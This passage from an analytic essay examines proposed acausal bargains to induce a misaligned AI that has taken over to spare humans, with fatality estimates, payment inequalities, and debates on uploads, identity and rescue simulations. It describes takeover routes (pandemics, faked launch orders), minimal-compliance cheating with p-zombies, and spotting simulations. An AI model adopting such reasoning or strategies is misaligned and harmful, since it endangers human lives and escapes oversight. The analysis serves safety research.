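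The AI can also put off deciding whether to leave the gap in the Dyson sphere until it starts building the sphere. By then it may be much better at judging whether anyone will reward it for sparing humans, and if it concludes that nobody will, it can kill them. Matolcsi tries to rule this out by requiring the AI to change its own code early on.

### Deaths the bargain would not prevent

Matolcsi's deduction for deaths is far too small to restrain an AI that is still fighting for control. Suppose a massacre would raise the AI's chance of winning by one percentage point. Forgoing it would be as bad for the AI as a delay of 50 million years, which is how long Ord calculates it takes to lose one per cent of the reachable universe. If the branches have equal measure, the payers would have to offer the AI more than a hundredth of everything they owned to prevent the massacre. Matolcsi's ten-millionth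 would be enough only if the massacre raised the AI's chance of winning by less than one in ten million.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates how many people would die, and from what, if a misaligned AI took over. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
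| An AI that wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | no figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover assume that industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone. Overall, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average about half of those now living would be killed. He counts people as dead if the AI uploads them against their will and they wouldn't accept it on reflection. Christiano had reached a similar view in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, putting the chance that a takeover would kill billions closer to 50% than 99%.

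The estimate for industrial expansion already takes trade into account. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep humans alive, either because it cares about them a little or because somebody trades with it for their survival. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight reason isn't enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or never gets around to something so minor. That leaves about a 70% chance that the AI acts on such a reason. When a commenter asked how much of this depended on trade, he guessed 60%, with the rest depending on kindness.

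Greenblatt's figures imply that even if the bargain prevented every death from industrial expansion, the takeover would still kill a quarter of humanity on average, or about two billion people, and carry a one-in-twenty chance of extinction.

The average is very uncertain, since Greenblatt thinks a takeover might kill most people or almost nobody. He thinks a weaker AI would be more likely to kill on a large scale because it would need to. He was partly persuaded by a comparison with coups, which usually kill only a small part of the population because bloodshed tends to make them harder to carry out. Several readers replied that coup leaders want a country to govern, or at least want to avoid sanctions, and an AI might want neither. Greenblatt answered that mass killing could still be a poor strategy for an AI gaining power gradually, since it would provoke a stronger response. An AI might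 also need human allies for a while. But if there were many rogue AIs, at least one would be more likely to gain from a pandemic.

One reader suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war by faking launch orders, then rebuild with robots. Greenblatt thinks a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, but that could still be nearly two billion people whom the bargain had not protected.

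In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a page of short forum posts, Levin argues that Greenblatt puts too much weight on outcomes in which about half of humanity dies. He thinks people would fight rather than wait quietly while the oceans boiled, and that either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also expects societies to hold out until their hospitals, power grids and armies fail, and then to collapse quickly. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, which commonly kill everyone on board and much more rarely kill about half. He doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against galaxies, because AI systems that defy people today often seem to be acting irrationally.

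Levin's overall forecast gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny captive remnant, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Assuming a takeover, he expects 89% of people to die. That figure roughly follows if only the first two outcomes involve a takeover and half of humanity dies in the second. On that reading, he gives almost no chance to a takeover that spares nearly everyone, which is what the bargain is supposed to achieve. But he doesn't discuss what an AI would do if somebody offered it something in return for sparing people. His point about resistance would still be a problem for whoever made the offer, because people who don't know about the bargain, or don't believe in it, may attack an AI that was going to leave them alone.

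Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised the chance of industrial expansion killing more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. He also gave a 75% chance that trade would make it worthwhile for an AI to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive, provided that it cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for something else. A reader of the version on Redwood Research's site put the chance that the AI would have even a slight reason to spare people at only 10–15%, and attributed 1% to trade with human branches that had solved alignment. Like Soares, the reader expected those branches to be too rare to offer much.

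### From a guarded remnant to a solar system

Survivors could live in very different conditions. Levin's remnant would be the worst off, a tiny fraction of humanity kept in "zoo-like conditions" with no power. The AI would decide what these people ate, whom they met and whether they had children, and they could govern themselves only if it let them. If there were only a few dozen of them, the AI might have to arrange births to limit inbreeding.

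Greenblatt's shelters could hold everyone who survived the takeover, but the people inside would depend on the AI for air, water and food. Whether the shelters resembled cities or barracks would depend on how much the AI thought the bargain required it to build. Each new baby would need space and supplies, so the AI could control the birth rate by deciding whether to add rooms. People might run their own schools and courts, but the AI could still shut off their air. Greenblatt suggests that the AI could improve the shelters as it grew richer. After the first few years this would take very little of its resources, but an AI aiming at minimal compliance would do it only if the bargain required it.

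The reader who put the chance of mercy at 10–15% also described an AI that might, of its own accord, provide shelters and nothing more. It counts each killing as a loss of 1 and values a star at 10 in human hands and 1,000 in its own. Killing eight billion people would be a far greater loss to it than the solar system is worth, so it waits for them. But with these values, it has no reason to give them more than they need to survive. It also has no reason to let them have children, since it counts a killing as a loss but doesn't count a birth as a gain.

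On an intact Earth, people could grow their own food and live without daily help from the AI. This is the reserve Matolcsi wants, and life there would feel most like life today, at least for people whose countries had survived the takeover. They could keep their governments, which could set taxes and fight over borders but not build advanced AI or anything else the AI considered a threat. People would still have to trust the AI to keep its factories from overheating the planet and to deal with incoming asteroids.

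At the generous end, humans would eventually control the whole solar system, which Greenblatt thinks the payers could probably obtain. The Sun's entire output would give them two billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight. They could build new habitats when they ran out of room, and groups that disagreed could move apart. But they would also be better able to build a rival AI or interfere with the AI's plans, so Habryka's worry about living humans applies more strongly than if they had only Earth. The AI would therefore have reason to spread well beyond the solar system before handing it over, and to watch anyone trying to leave. Greenblatt mentions giving people a star after a few decades. Until then, they would presumably live on Earth or in shelters.

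Even with the whole solar system, if the population grew by one per cent a year and each person used as much sunlight as now, people would need the Sun's entire output after about 2,150 years, far short of the billion years Matolcsi asks for. On any of these reserves, somebody would eventually have to limit births, and that could be the AI unless the bargain specified otherwise.

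## Humans scanned, then revived or run as software

An AI that left people on Earth or in shelters would have to keep the planet cool or the shelters supplied with air, and watch the people for as long as they lived. It could avoid nearly all of this by scanning everyone's brain and disposing of the bodies. It could then use the Earth for factories immediately, with nobody to sabotage them. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Habryka says he would be quite surprised if an AI left today's people alive, but thinks it might take some quick brain scans and revive humanity a few years later. Greenblatt also expects the AI to give up much less if it kills everyone and keeps scans, though he adds that people obviously don't want this.

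A maximiser will take people's wishes into account only if the payment depends on them. If the payers would accept scans, scanning is the most likely form of minimal compliance. Soon after a takeover, the AI may not know what the payers would reward, and storing scans also lets it wait until it does. If it then concludes that nobody will pay, it can delete the scans, which is easier than killing a living population.

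### Stored, run or rebuilt

An AI with eight billion brain scans can leave them in storage, run them as uploads, or use them to build new bodies and put them on a planet. People might call any of these "preserving humanity", but nobody thinks or feels anything if the scans just stay in storage.

Storing the scans would take very little material. A human brain has roughly 200 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a scan recorded ten bytes for each synapse, one person's scan would take up two million gigabytes, and a medium as dense as DNA could store scans of all of humanity in less than a hundred tonnes.

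Running the scans would take more resources, but still very few. A brain uses about 20 watts. If the AI's computers were as efficient as brains, eight billion uploads would need less than a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Greenblatt puts the resources needed to run uploads far below 10⁻²⁵ of the universe. With 10²¹ stars in reach, that is far less than a ten-thousandth of one star.

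Rebuilding people takes at least a habitable planet, and the AI could wait a long time before providing one. The commenter avturchin suggests that it could move everyone into a simulation, or into a space station weighing about a trillion tonnes (125 tonnes per person), then turn another planet into a new Earth after a few thousand years. In his proposal, the AI would compensate people for the inconvenience with happiness and immortality. Greenblatt thinks even giving humans a whole star after a few decades would take well under 10⁻²⁰ of all resources.

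The AI therefore has the resources to do any of the three. But a maximiser picks storage unless something better for the humans earns it more, so the wording of the offer matters. Matolcsi offers two planets for uploads only if the AI runs them, and nothing for an archive that nobody opens. That archive might qualify under a looser offer to reward any AI that "preserved" humanity.

A promise to revive people later has a similar weakness if it sets no date. Each year the AI can gain a little by using the planet or the computers for something else and putting off the revival for another year. The people in storage wouldn't notice the delay, even if it never ended.

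### What a scan would have to capture

Nobody today can make a scan of the kind this bargain assumes. Whole-brain emulations are computer systems that mirror the causal structure of a brain to some chosen level of detail. Bradley and Saad (2025) say in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that fine-grained emulations of human brains may not be feasible for decades, if ever, although AI might speed up the research.

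The examples that Bradley and Saad collect show that researchers are still far from being able to scan a human brain and run it as software. Researchers have mapped the central part of a fruit fly's brain, with about 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses. Others have begun to simulate the whole nervous system of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, but only imperfectly and for a few kinds of behaviour. Biologists have had that worm's wiring diagram since 1986, so a good map of a brain isn't enough to run it. One team has simulated a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, but the simulation ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled and didn't contain anyone's memories.

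A victorious AI might solve these problems quickly, but it would still have to decide how much detail to record. If it complied only minimally, it would record as little as the other parties to the bargain would accept. A coarse scan might produce an upload that talks like the original and keeps most of the same memories but lacks some skills or attachments that nobody thought to test for.

Running a scanned human as software might not produce the original person at all. In a story that Bradley and Saad use to test moral intuitions, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma has a coherent, human-like mind, but she isn't any of the volunteers, and the company is still far from able to upload a particular person. An AI that had to show the payers eight billion human minds might find it easier to invent them than to recover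 the originals.

### How much time scanning saves

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expected that keeping people alive for generations would take far more than a thousand times the resources needed to keep them "on ice" until somebody wanted them. That seems right for upkeep alone, but Greenblatt replied that the AI's main loss in both cases is the delay at the start. Either way, it has to round people up, and then it has to build shelters for them or scan them before they die. He thinks the two delays are comparable.

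Scanning everyone in a month would mean scanning about 3,000 people every second. If each brain took hours, the AI would need tens of millions of machines, and it might be able to build simple shelters just as fast. In that case, scanning would save no time. The AI could save time by freezing or chemically fixing people and scanning them later, but it would still have to reach them first.

Scanning doesn't rescue people from the takeover itself. A pandemic that killed most of humanity in a week would destroy most brains before the AI could scan them. Greenblatt therefore treats the AI as losing the same amount by not killing people during the takeover, whether it plans to shelter or upload them.

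Scanning removes the danger Habryka sees in living people, which is that they could build a rival AI, because people run as software on the AI's own computers can't build one unless the AI lets them.

### The extra payment for living bodies

Suppose the payers would reward either scans or living people, but offer more for living people. Let *g* be the gap between the two payments and *d* the extra loss to the AI from leaving people physically alive, compared with scanning them. As before, *p* is the measure of the payers' branch and 1 − *p* the measure of the AI's. An AI that values all resources equally leaves people alive only if

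*pg* > (1 − *p*)*d*.

When an AI chooses between keeping people alive and keeping only their scans, the reward it would get either way doesn't affect the choice. If it could get a thousand galaxies for scans and a thousand galaxies plus one planet for living people, only the extra planet would give it a reason to keep them alive.

On his list, Matolcsi offers the AI ten planets for leaving people alone and two for uploading them, a difference of eight. If leaving them alone delays the AI by one year more than scanning them would, the AI loses about three galaxies at Ord's rate. With a hundred billion stars per galaxy and, conservatively, one planet per star, that is about 300 billion planets. If the branches have equal measure, the eight extra planets would make up for less than a thousandth of a second of delay, so the AI scans everyone.

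Taken literally, the list doesn't justify scanning either. Two planets would make up for only about 0.2 milliseconds of delay, and an AI that can't scan everyone that fast does better by killing them all and keeping no scans. Matolcsi avoids this by promising the AI more than it loses from the delay, but this protects living bodies only if the extra goes solely to an AI that leaves people physically alive. If the same three galaxies are added to the rewards for scanning people and for leaving them alive, the difference is still eight planets and the AI still scans.

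The gap must also be larger when alignment usually fails. If failed branches outweigh successful ones four to one, *p* is one fifth, and the gap must be more than four times the AI's extra loss.

| Extra loss from leaving people alive | Gap needed, equal measure | Gap needed, failures four times as heavy |
|---|---|---|
| One month's delay, at Ord's rate | 0.25 galaxies | 1 galaxy |
| One year's delay, at Ord's rate | 3 galaxies | 12 galaxies |
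| One year's delay, at Matolcsi's ceiling for rival aliens | 200 galaxies | 800 galaxies |
| A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything to humans | 20 galaxies | 80 galaxies |

For one year at Ord's rate, the gap has to rise from eight planets to more than 1.2 trillion. That is still a tiny part of what the people offering the planets would own, and every figure in the table is below the 2,000 galaxies that Matolcsi expects people to give up.

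Under the inequality, the AI may also leave people alive in return for very little. If it isn't ready to launch its probes, leaving the Earth alone may not delay it. Its extra loss is then little more than the Earth itself and the resources needed to guard it. Even at four to one, eight planets would be enough if that loss came to less than two planets. The choice between scanning people and leaving them alone therefore depends much more on the AI's timetable than on how it values a planet.

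### Whether the scanned person survives

Whether the payers should offer such a large premium depends partly on what happens to a person whose brain is scanned and destroyed.

Derek Parfit considered almost exactly this case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine on Earth records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body, and another machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers his life and carries on with his plans. Parfit then imagines a newer machine that leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so that he can talk to his replica on Mars while knowing he will die within days. The two can't both be the same person as the man who entered the machine. Parfit concludes that what matters is whether someone in the future has the right psychological connections to him, such as his memories, intentions and character, whatever causes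 them, and not whether that person is him. On this view, destruction followed by replication is about as good as ordinary survival.

If those offering the AI resources agree with Parfit, they have no reason to offer much extra for the original bodies, though they might still care about freedom or about life on Earth. They should put their resources toward accurate scans and making sure that revival happens. A scan that is never revived produces no future person with those memories, so it is no better than death. Psychological connection comes in degrees, so they should offer less for a scan that loses half of someone's memories than for a faithful one.

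David Chalmers is less certain about whether a person survives being uploaded. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he gives an argument for each side. Suppose a scanner copies his brain without harming it and someone runs the copy. The original is still Chalmers, so the copy seems to be somebody else, and it is hard to see how killing the original would turn the copy into him. Now suppose surgeons replace one per cent of his brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After a hundred months he is entirely artificial, yet it seems implausible that he dies in any particular month. If he survives that, he might also survive the same process done in hours or seconds, which looks much like destroying the brain and starting a copy.

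Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but not that they would survive destructive uploading, which a victorious AI in a hurry would use. Replacing one per cent of the brain each month would take more than eight years, during which the AI would have to keep everyone alive and healthy. It could carry out the replacement in shelters once its expansion was under way, but by then it would already have accepted most of the delay that scanning was supposed to avoid. Anyone bargaining with the AI who shares Chalmers's doubts should therefore bargain for shelters first and let people decide about gradual uploading later.

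Others think that uploading can't save anyone. In *The Human Animal* (1997), Eric Olson argues that each of us is an organism, and that an organism exists only as long as its life continues. Copying someone's memories into a computer doesn't move the organism, and building a new body from the scan makes a second organism with the first one's memories. On Olson's view, an AI that scans everyone and later builds perfect replicas has killed eight billion people and created eight billion new ones. Anyone bargaining to save the people now living should offer nothing for this, although they might offer something for the continuation of the human species.

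If the AI instead froze whole bodies and later revived them, some people with a biological view of identity might say that the same organism had come back, while others would say that its life had ended. The bodies would weigh around half a billion tonnes, far more than the scans but still very little for an AI that was taking planets apart. The AI's bargaining partners, if unsure about identity, might therefore ask it to keep the bodies as well, or at least the brains. The AI could do this only if scanning didn't destroy them.

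### Whether anyone is there

An upload might have all of someone's memories and still not be conscious. This doubt is separate from whether the upload would be the same person as the original. A rebuilt human body would presumably be conscious even if it belonged to a new person.

Chalmers thinks a good enough upload would be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that behave identically. The person would still say that colours looked as vivid as ever. If their experience had faded, they would be badly wrong about it while thinking clearly, and Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the experience would remain. John Searle disagrees, arguing in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough to produce a mind, just as a simulated storm doesn't leave anyone wet. He thinks that brains produce consciousness through their biology,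 and that a machine would need the same causal powers to be conscious.

Matolcsi leaves this question to the payers' AIs, but his own scheme suggests how a victorious AI might cheat. He would prefer to fill his simulated takeovers with actors or "p-zombies", beings that act like people but have no experiences, so that he doesn't make people suffer. He hopes the AI in the simulation won't be able to tell the difference. If p-zombies can be made in software, a victorious AI could fill a virtual world with them too.

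Asking the uploads whether they are conscious wouldn't help much. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Stephen Fowler compares a person to a program that wants to know whether its server rack is red or blue. The program can call a function that reports the colour, but similar programs would get the answer "blue" even on red racks, so the answer proves nothing. In the same way, he argues, a p-zombie would conclude that it was conscious. Another commenter, green_leaf, replied that a zombie only acts as if it believes things, so conscious people can know they aren't zombies. Even if green_leaf is right, the payers can't use this knowledge, because they can observe only what the uploads do and how their software works.

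The payers' AIs might settle the question by finding a correct theory of consciousness. The victorious AI would then have to predict their answer, perhaps before it understood the theory itself. If it thought there was a fair chance that the payers would reject uploads, it would have a reason to keep biological humans, or at least enough information to rebuild them.

| Position | Scans run as software | Bodies rebuilt from scans | What the payers should pay for |
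|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit: psychological connection is what matters | About as good as survival, if conscious | About as good as survival | Accurate scans and a definite date for revival |
| Chalmers: gradual uploading is probably safe, destructive uploading is doubtful | Uncertain | Uncertain | Living people, with gradual uploading later |
| Olson: a person is an organism | Death | Death, followed by a new person | Living people only |
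| Searle: running a program doesn't produce a mind | Nobody there | Conscious, but perhaps someone new | Living or rebuilt bodies |

### What a small doubt is worth

Those making the offer can decide its size without settling any of this. Let *q* be the probability they assign to a scanned and revived person surviving in the way that matters. Let *S* be what they would give up to save everyone for certain if the branches had equal measure. Persuading the AI to leave people alive instead of scanning them is then worth (1 − *q*)*S* to them, before weighting by branch measure, because scanning would have worked anyway with probability *q*.

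The payers gain from offering the larger gap if (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*S* is more than *pg*. The AI accepts if *pg* is more than (1 − *p*)*d*. Some gap satisfies both whenever

(1 − *q*)*S* > *d*.

The measure drops out of the calculation, as it did in the original trade, though the payers still need enough galaxies to pay. If *S* is worth Matolcsi's 2,000 galaxies and leaving people alive makes the AI lose three more galaxies than scanning would, the payers should pay for people to be left alive unless they are more than 99.85% sure that scanning is as good. If the extra loss is 200 galaxies, they should accept scans once they are more than 90% sure. Few philosophers would claim to be that sure about personal identity and machine consciousness together.

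The result is different if the payers would give up much less. If they valued everyone's survival at only four galaxies, a three-galaxy loss would be worth covering only if they thought scanning had less than a one-in-four chance of working. They might then choose uploading even if they thought it would probably kill the people scanned.

### How an upload might live

Even parties to the bargain who accept uploading have to specify what "running" someone means. Emma's story shows how much the word could allow. OpenMind erases her memory whenever she makes a choice it dislikes, and often when she behaves well. Instead of letting her sleep, which would waste computing power, it resets her to a moment when she was rested. It finds that she does office work best when she thinks she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday. It also makes short-lived copies of her to solve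 parts of a problem and report back. She goes through about ten million subjective years of this in just under two calendar years.

Bradley and Saad use the story to identify ten wrongs that developers could easily commit while trying to align such a mind. Their developers are humans who want to make an emulation safe and useful, but an AI might do similar things to its uploads to save computing power or stop them causing trouble. Matolcsi doesn't say how long the AI must run the uploads, at what speed, whether it may edit them, or what rules apply to copies.

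Those giving up planets in the bargain also face two kinds of error. If they trade the planets for software that feels nothing, the planets are wasted and nobody has survived. If they wrongly assume the software feels nothing, they may leave billions of people to be edited and erased. Bradley and Saad think a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. The bargain could apply that low standard to its ban on cruelty and a much higher one to what counts as survival.

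Emma's mind doesn't age like a body, but her performance falls drastically if OpenMind runs her for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. If uploads had the same weakness, the AI could give them longer lives by editing their minds to last, or it could return them every century to the state in which it scanned them. With resets, each person would live through ten million separate centuries in a billion years and remember at most one of them at any time.

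## Copies run by the payers instead of by the AI

Anyone who would accept uploads may not need the victorious AI to run them. The payers have their own computers and planets, and an AI they can trust. They could run the lost people themselves, without resetting them every century to save trouble, and keep the galaxies they would otherwise have given away. If this kind of rescue simulation is as good as survival, the bargain has no purpose.

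### Versions of the objection

Habryka said in an aside in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that he wasn't sure he should prefer saving humanity in another universe to simulating it, or physically rebuilding the Earth, in the universe where he already had a superintelligence. Simulating or rebuilding seemed a lot easier to him. He later argued more bluntly that the trade leaves humanity with fewer planets in total, so people who want more experience of a surviving Earth should just create it.

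Soares came to the same idea through the insurance contract between young civilisations. He asked why distant members of the pool who want to help shouldn't "cut out the middleman" and run some civilisation that died, which would save them the transaction costs of dealing with the AI. He doubted that finding the right people to run would be much harder than finding out what the AI that killed them wanted.

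Another commenter would still bargain with the AI, but only for an instant, painless death. The payers would then run the same people themselves. To save computing power, they could first flip some quantum coins, whose every outcome happens in some branch, and run the people only if the coins landed a certain way. With ten coins, the people would live on in about a thousandth of the payers' branches, which would cut the average amount of computing by the same factor. This makes sense only to someone who thinks that living on in at least one branch is enough, an idea known as quantum immortality. But such a person has little reason to fear a takeover, at least if the branches that kept control of their AI already contain versions of the same people.

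In the last version, aligned AIs simulate many possible worlds and look for people who are about to die, whether from a misaligned AI or another cause. They lift these people out and let them live in the payers' world. This differs in substance from Matolcsi's scheme, although the commenter who suggested it couldn't see how. Matolcsi's simulations are meant to give the victorious AI a reason to spare the people in its branch, and lifting people out of a simulation gives it no such reason.

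### What a rescue would take

Habryka is probably right that a rescue is easier, at least if the payers know whom to run. Let *r* be the resources they need to keep one population going at home, and *c* what the AI gives up by sparing one. The measure of the payers' branch is again *p*. If the copies are to have as much measure as the people who died, the payers must run (1 − *p*)/*p* populations, which takes

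(1 − *p*)*r*/*p*.

In the trade, they must give the AI more than

(1 − *p*)*c*/*p*.

The factor in front is the same, so a rescue takes less whenever *r* is smaller than *c*, however rarely alignment succeeds.

If sparing people delays the AI by a month, *c* is about a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars. Rebuilding an Earth at home takes one planet. Running eight billion people as software takes far less, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output if the computers are as efficient as brains. A rebuilt Earth takes as much as a spared one only if the AI loses nothing but the Earth.

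### Choosing whom to run

The victorious AI has direct access to the people to be copied. The payers can't see into its branch, so they have no bodies, scans or records from after the two histories split. They have to reconstruct people from the shared past and guess the rest.

The payers would first decide how far back to look for the split. If it came a few weeks before the takeover, they know the lost people well, because other versions of the same people are living among them. But Soares thinks such payers would be extremely rare, since the outcome would already have been nearly settled. If the split came 50 years earlier, there are more payers, but chance has changed which children were born, and the payers have many more lost populations to consider. Soares expects them to favour the people closest to them, such as versions of themselves that nearly died.

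Next, the payers would take the world as it was at the split, vary the chance events that followed, and work out how each version develops. They would keep the versions in which an AI takes over.

The payers would then pick one population at random. Soares supposes, for illustration, that one branch in a billion keeps control and the rest fail. Thirty quantum coin flips have about a billion possible outcomes, so the payers could flip thirty coins and run the population matching the result. Payers in other branches would get different results, whereas with a fixed rule they might all choose the same population.

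Finally, the payers would run that history up to the deaths, take the people out and give them somewhere to live. A copy that remembers the takeover has to live through it, so the payers would be putting eight billion people through the terror again. They could stop the run a day early, but the copies would then lack the last day of the originals' lives.

The payers don't know the exact state of the world at the split, so they can sample only from histories that look plausible, and most of these have almost no measure. Soares compares this to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has long since spread out. Someone could easily write down an arrangement of molecules that fits the present temperature and pressure, but if they ran it backwards, the gas would almost certainly never gather in the corner. To find an arrangement that works, they would more or less have to simulate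 the gas from the beginning. For histories of the Earth, this could mean calculating a good part of the quantum multiverse since the Big Bang.

Soares measures the payers' remaining uncertainty in bits. Each extra bit doubles the ratio of plausible histories to histories that carry real weight, so it halves the share of runs that reach people in the histories with real weight. He thinks it is very generous to assume that payers could reduce their uncertainty to 50 bits by using a ten-millionth of the universe to improve their guesses. At 50 bits, about one run in a million billion reaches the right people, and he wouldn't be surprised if the payers were left with a thousand bits.

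| Form of rescue | Resources for one population | Uncertainty at which it takes as much as paying for a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output | about 85 bits |
| A rebuilt Earth | one planet | about 34 bits |

At 50 bits, running people as software still takes fewer resources than paying the AI, but rebuilding Earths takes more. At a thousand bits, neither is possible, since the payers would need about 10³⁰¹ runs for each success and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ protons. The table also leaves out the computing needed to simulate each history, which could far exceed the upkeep of the people in it.

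Soares at first thought that the same uncertainty would ruin the trade, because the payers would be offering gifts to AIs that hardly exist. Matolcsi disagreed and proposed a bet, and Soares withdrew the argument while they were settling the terms. A victorious AI should accept the deal as long as it can't predict any difference between the values of real AIs and those of the AIs the payers simulate. Soares added that the payers might not have to guess if they could find nearby alien civilisations about to build a misaligned AI.

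This concession also weakens his case for having the payers run the copies themselves. A wrong guess in a rescue produces somebody else, but payers who reward the wrong AI in the trade may still save the right people, because every AI that takes the deal spares the humans in its own branch. A commenter disputed the concession, replying that most of the histories the payers would simulate don't occur anywhere in the quantum multiverse, so a perfect reasoner in a real one could tell that it wasn't in a simulation. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool in practice. If the victorious AI can tell the difference, bad guesses hurt the trade as well.

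### Covering one another's misses

Alexey Turchin, who posts as avturchin, responded to the problem of guessing in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He imagines trying to resurrect a particular person by filling a file with quantum random data. If a scan takes up two million gigabytes, the chance of success is one in two to the power of 16 quadrillion. But if there are about as many branches as possible files, and somebody tries the experiment in each, then on average one of them gets the right person. An experimenter who gets a stranger has resurrected someone whom an experimenter in another branch was looking for. If they all agree to look after whomever they resurrect, every possible person comes back somewhere.

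Turchin used the example to defend the trade, not to argue for rescue simulations, since a wrong model of one AI is a correct model of another. He thinks that, to a first approximation, people can ignore branch counting and consider only the chance that somebody builds an aligned AI, which he puts at 10%, give or take a factor of ten. He would then offer ten planets of paperclips for each planet with humans, one more than the AI needs to break even if the chance is 10%.

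His argument shows that no single payer needs to know whom to run, but not that the lost people would get a fair share of the copies. Suppose that population A died in 99 branches and population B in one, and that the payers make a hundred copies, flipping a fair coin for each to choose between A and B. B gets about 50 copies for one loss, while A gets about 50 for 99. If there are a million populations like B, each very rare but just as plausible as A, almost all the copies go to them and A gets practically none. To cover the losses evenly, the payers would have to draw each population in proportion to the measure in which it died, which requires the knowledge Soares says they lack.

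### People in base reality or good lives anywhere

Even payers who could draw perfectly might prefer to pay the AI. Matolcsi wants the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, and a copy in his own branch wouldn't prevent that. Greenblatt suspects that most people care about what happens in base reality. He thinks people with ordinary moral views would find it quite reasonable to bail out aliens who would have done the same for us, but wouldn't see the good in running simulations for this purpose.

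In the more familiar case of a ransom, someone might pay to free a hundred villagers from a gunman even if the same money would allow two hundred more children to be born and raised elsewhere, because the children's lives, though good, wouldn't free anybody. A payer who adds up good lives wherever they occur would choose the children. Such a payer would also have little reason to copy the dead in particular, since new people could be just as happy and creating them wouldn't require guessing who the dead were. Soares suggests a further reason for payers to keep their resources in their own universe. He thinks one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, because people enjoy themselves more together in one room than split between two.

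To show where counting copies leads, Habryka joked that he could promise to run so many simulations of an early Earth that survives that almost everyone living through this period would survive it. Nobody could then say that AI will kill us all. He could also win an argument about how fast AI will improve by promising to simulate a great many Earths on which it improves slowly. He meant this as a criticism of Matolcsi, though he granted that not dying in a base universe is more reasonable to want than winning an argument. But the criticism works much better against rescue simulations than against the trade, because the simulations change the proportion of people who have a certain experience, while the trade, if it works, changes what the AI does.

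The preference for base reality is hard to reconcile with the payers' belief that other branches exist and that many of them contain versions of the same people. The commenter who told Matolcsi that he already had a surviving Earth in the payers' branch attributed the preference to a deep intuition that there is only one of each of us. Greenblatt, arguing with Soares, agreed that wanting so badly not to die in base reality is a "kind of crazy" and incoherent thing to care about, because the payers could use those galaxies to create more happy simulated lives. Matolcsi conceded the commenter's point and added that he expects every moral theory to turn out somewhat incoherent.

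They may have conceded too much. A killing in one branch is still a killing, however many other branches exist, and someone can consistently want fewer killings, weighted by measure. Greenblatt says that caring only about base reality is basically equivalent to using a measure. The preference becomes incoherent if the same person also claims that a copy is just as good as the original. Calling it a preference for base reality is also slightly inaccurate, because the payers' computers and any Earth they rebuild are in base reality too. The trade protects existing people whom an AI is about to kill.

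Caring about the real world can also be a reason to do neither. Anthony DiGiovanni wrote under the same post that he intrinsically cares only about the real world and finds the arguments for counting merely possible worlds unconvincing. If the other branches aren't real, payers with his values have nobody to save. Wei Dai found it counterintuitive for an altruist's concern to keep shrinking to whichever worlds the altruist turned out to be in.

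### What a rescue would secure for someone facing a takeover

On Parfit's view, a rescue could be about as good as surviving, because he doesn't think it matters what causes the psychological connection. But the copy would have to match, and a run that split off from our history ten years before the takeover might produce someone with the same childhood but a different marriage. It also isn't clear what someone should expect if matching copies exist but have only a millionth of the original's measure. A believer in quantum immortality would expect to wake up among the payers. If measure works like probability, the chance of that is one in a million. Soares takes something like the second view. He advises people to expect "oblivion" after a misaligned AI takes over. After a car crash, he would likewise expect to wake up injured, if at all, and not in a rescue simulation.

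People who think they could survive uploading may still deny that they would survive as a rescue copy. An upload is scanned from the person's own brain, so it has its memories because the person lived through the events, whereas a rescue copy has the same memories because the payers guessed them. Anyone who thinks survival requires a causal link between the person's experiences and the copy's memories should regard the rescue copy as a new person who resembles them. On Olson's view, the copy is a new person even in a rebuilt body. On Searle's view, a copy run as software has no mind, so the payers would have to build bodies and somewhere to put them.

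If the copy counts as the same person, it might have a better life than the people the AI spares. It would live among humans or their allies, with a friendly AI and no enforced ban on building another, though possibly on a smaller allowance than everyone else. This also wouldn't require the victorious AI to predict anyone or keep any promise.

Everyone the victorious AI kills would still be dead in its own branch, and relying on copies could increase the number killed. If the AI predicts that the payers will be content with copies, it has no reason to expect a reward for sparing anyone. Soares points out that if people count a few scattered copies as survival, the AI could use the same reasoning and flip quantum coins to spare humanity in only a tiny fraction of its branches. The payers could discourage this by making the reward proportional to that fraction.

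Payers who are unsure whether a rescue counts can decide as they would for scans, except that *q*, their confidence that the rescue works, must now include the chance that they ran the right people. With even one bit of uncertainty about whom to run, half their runs produce the wrong people. They would then need more runs to get anywhere near 99.85% confidence, the level at which a three-galaxy delay stopped being worthwhile.

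## Human minds sold to other civilisations

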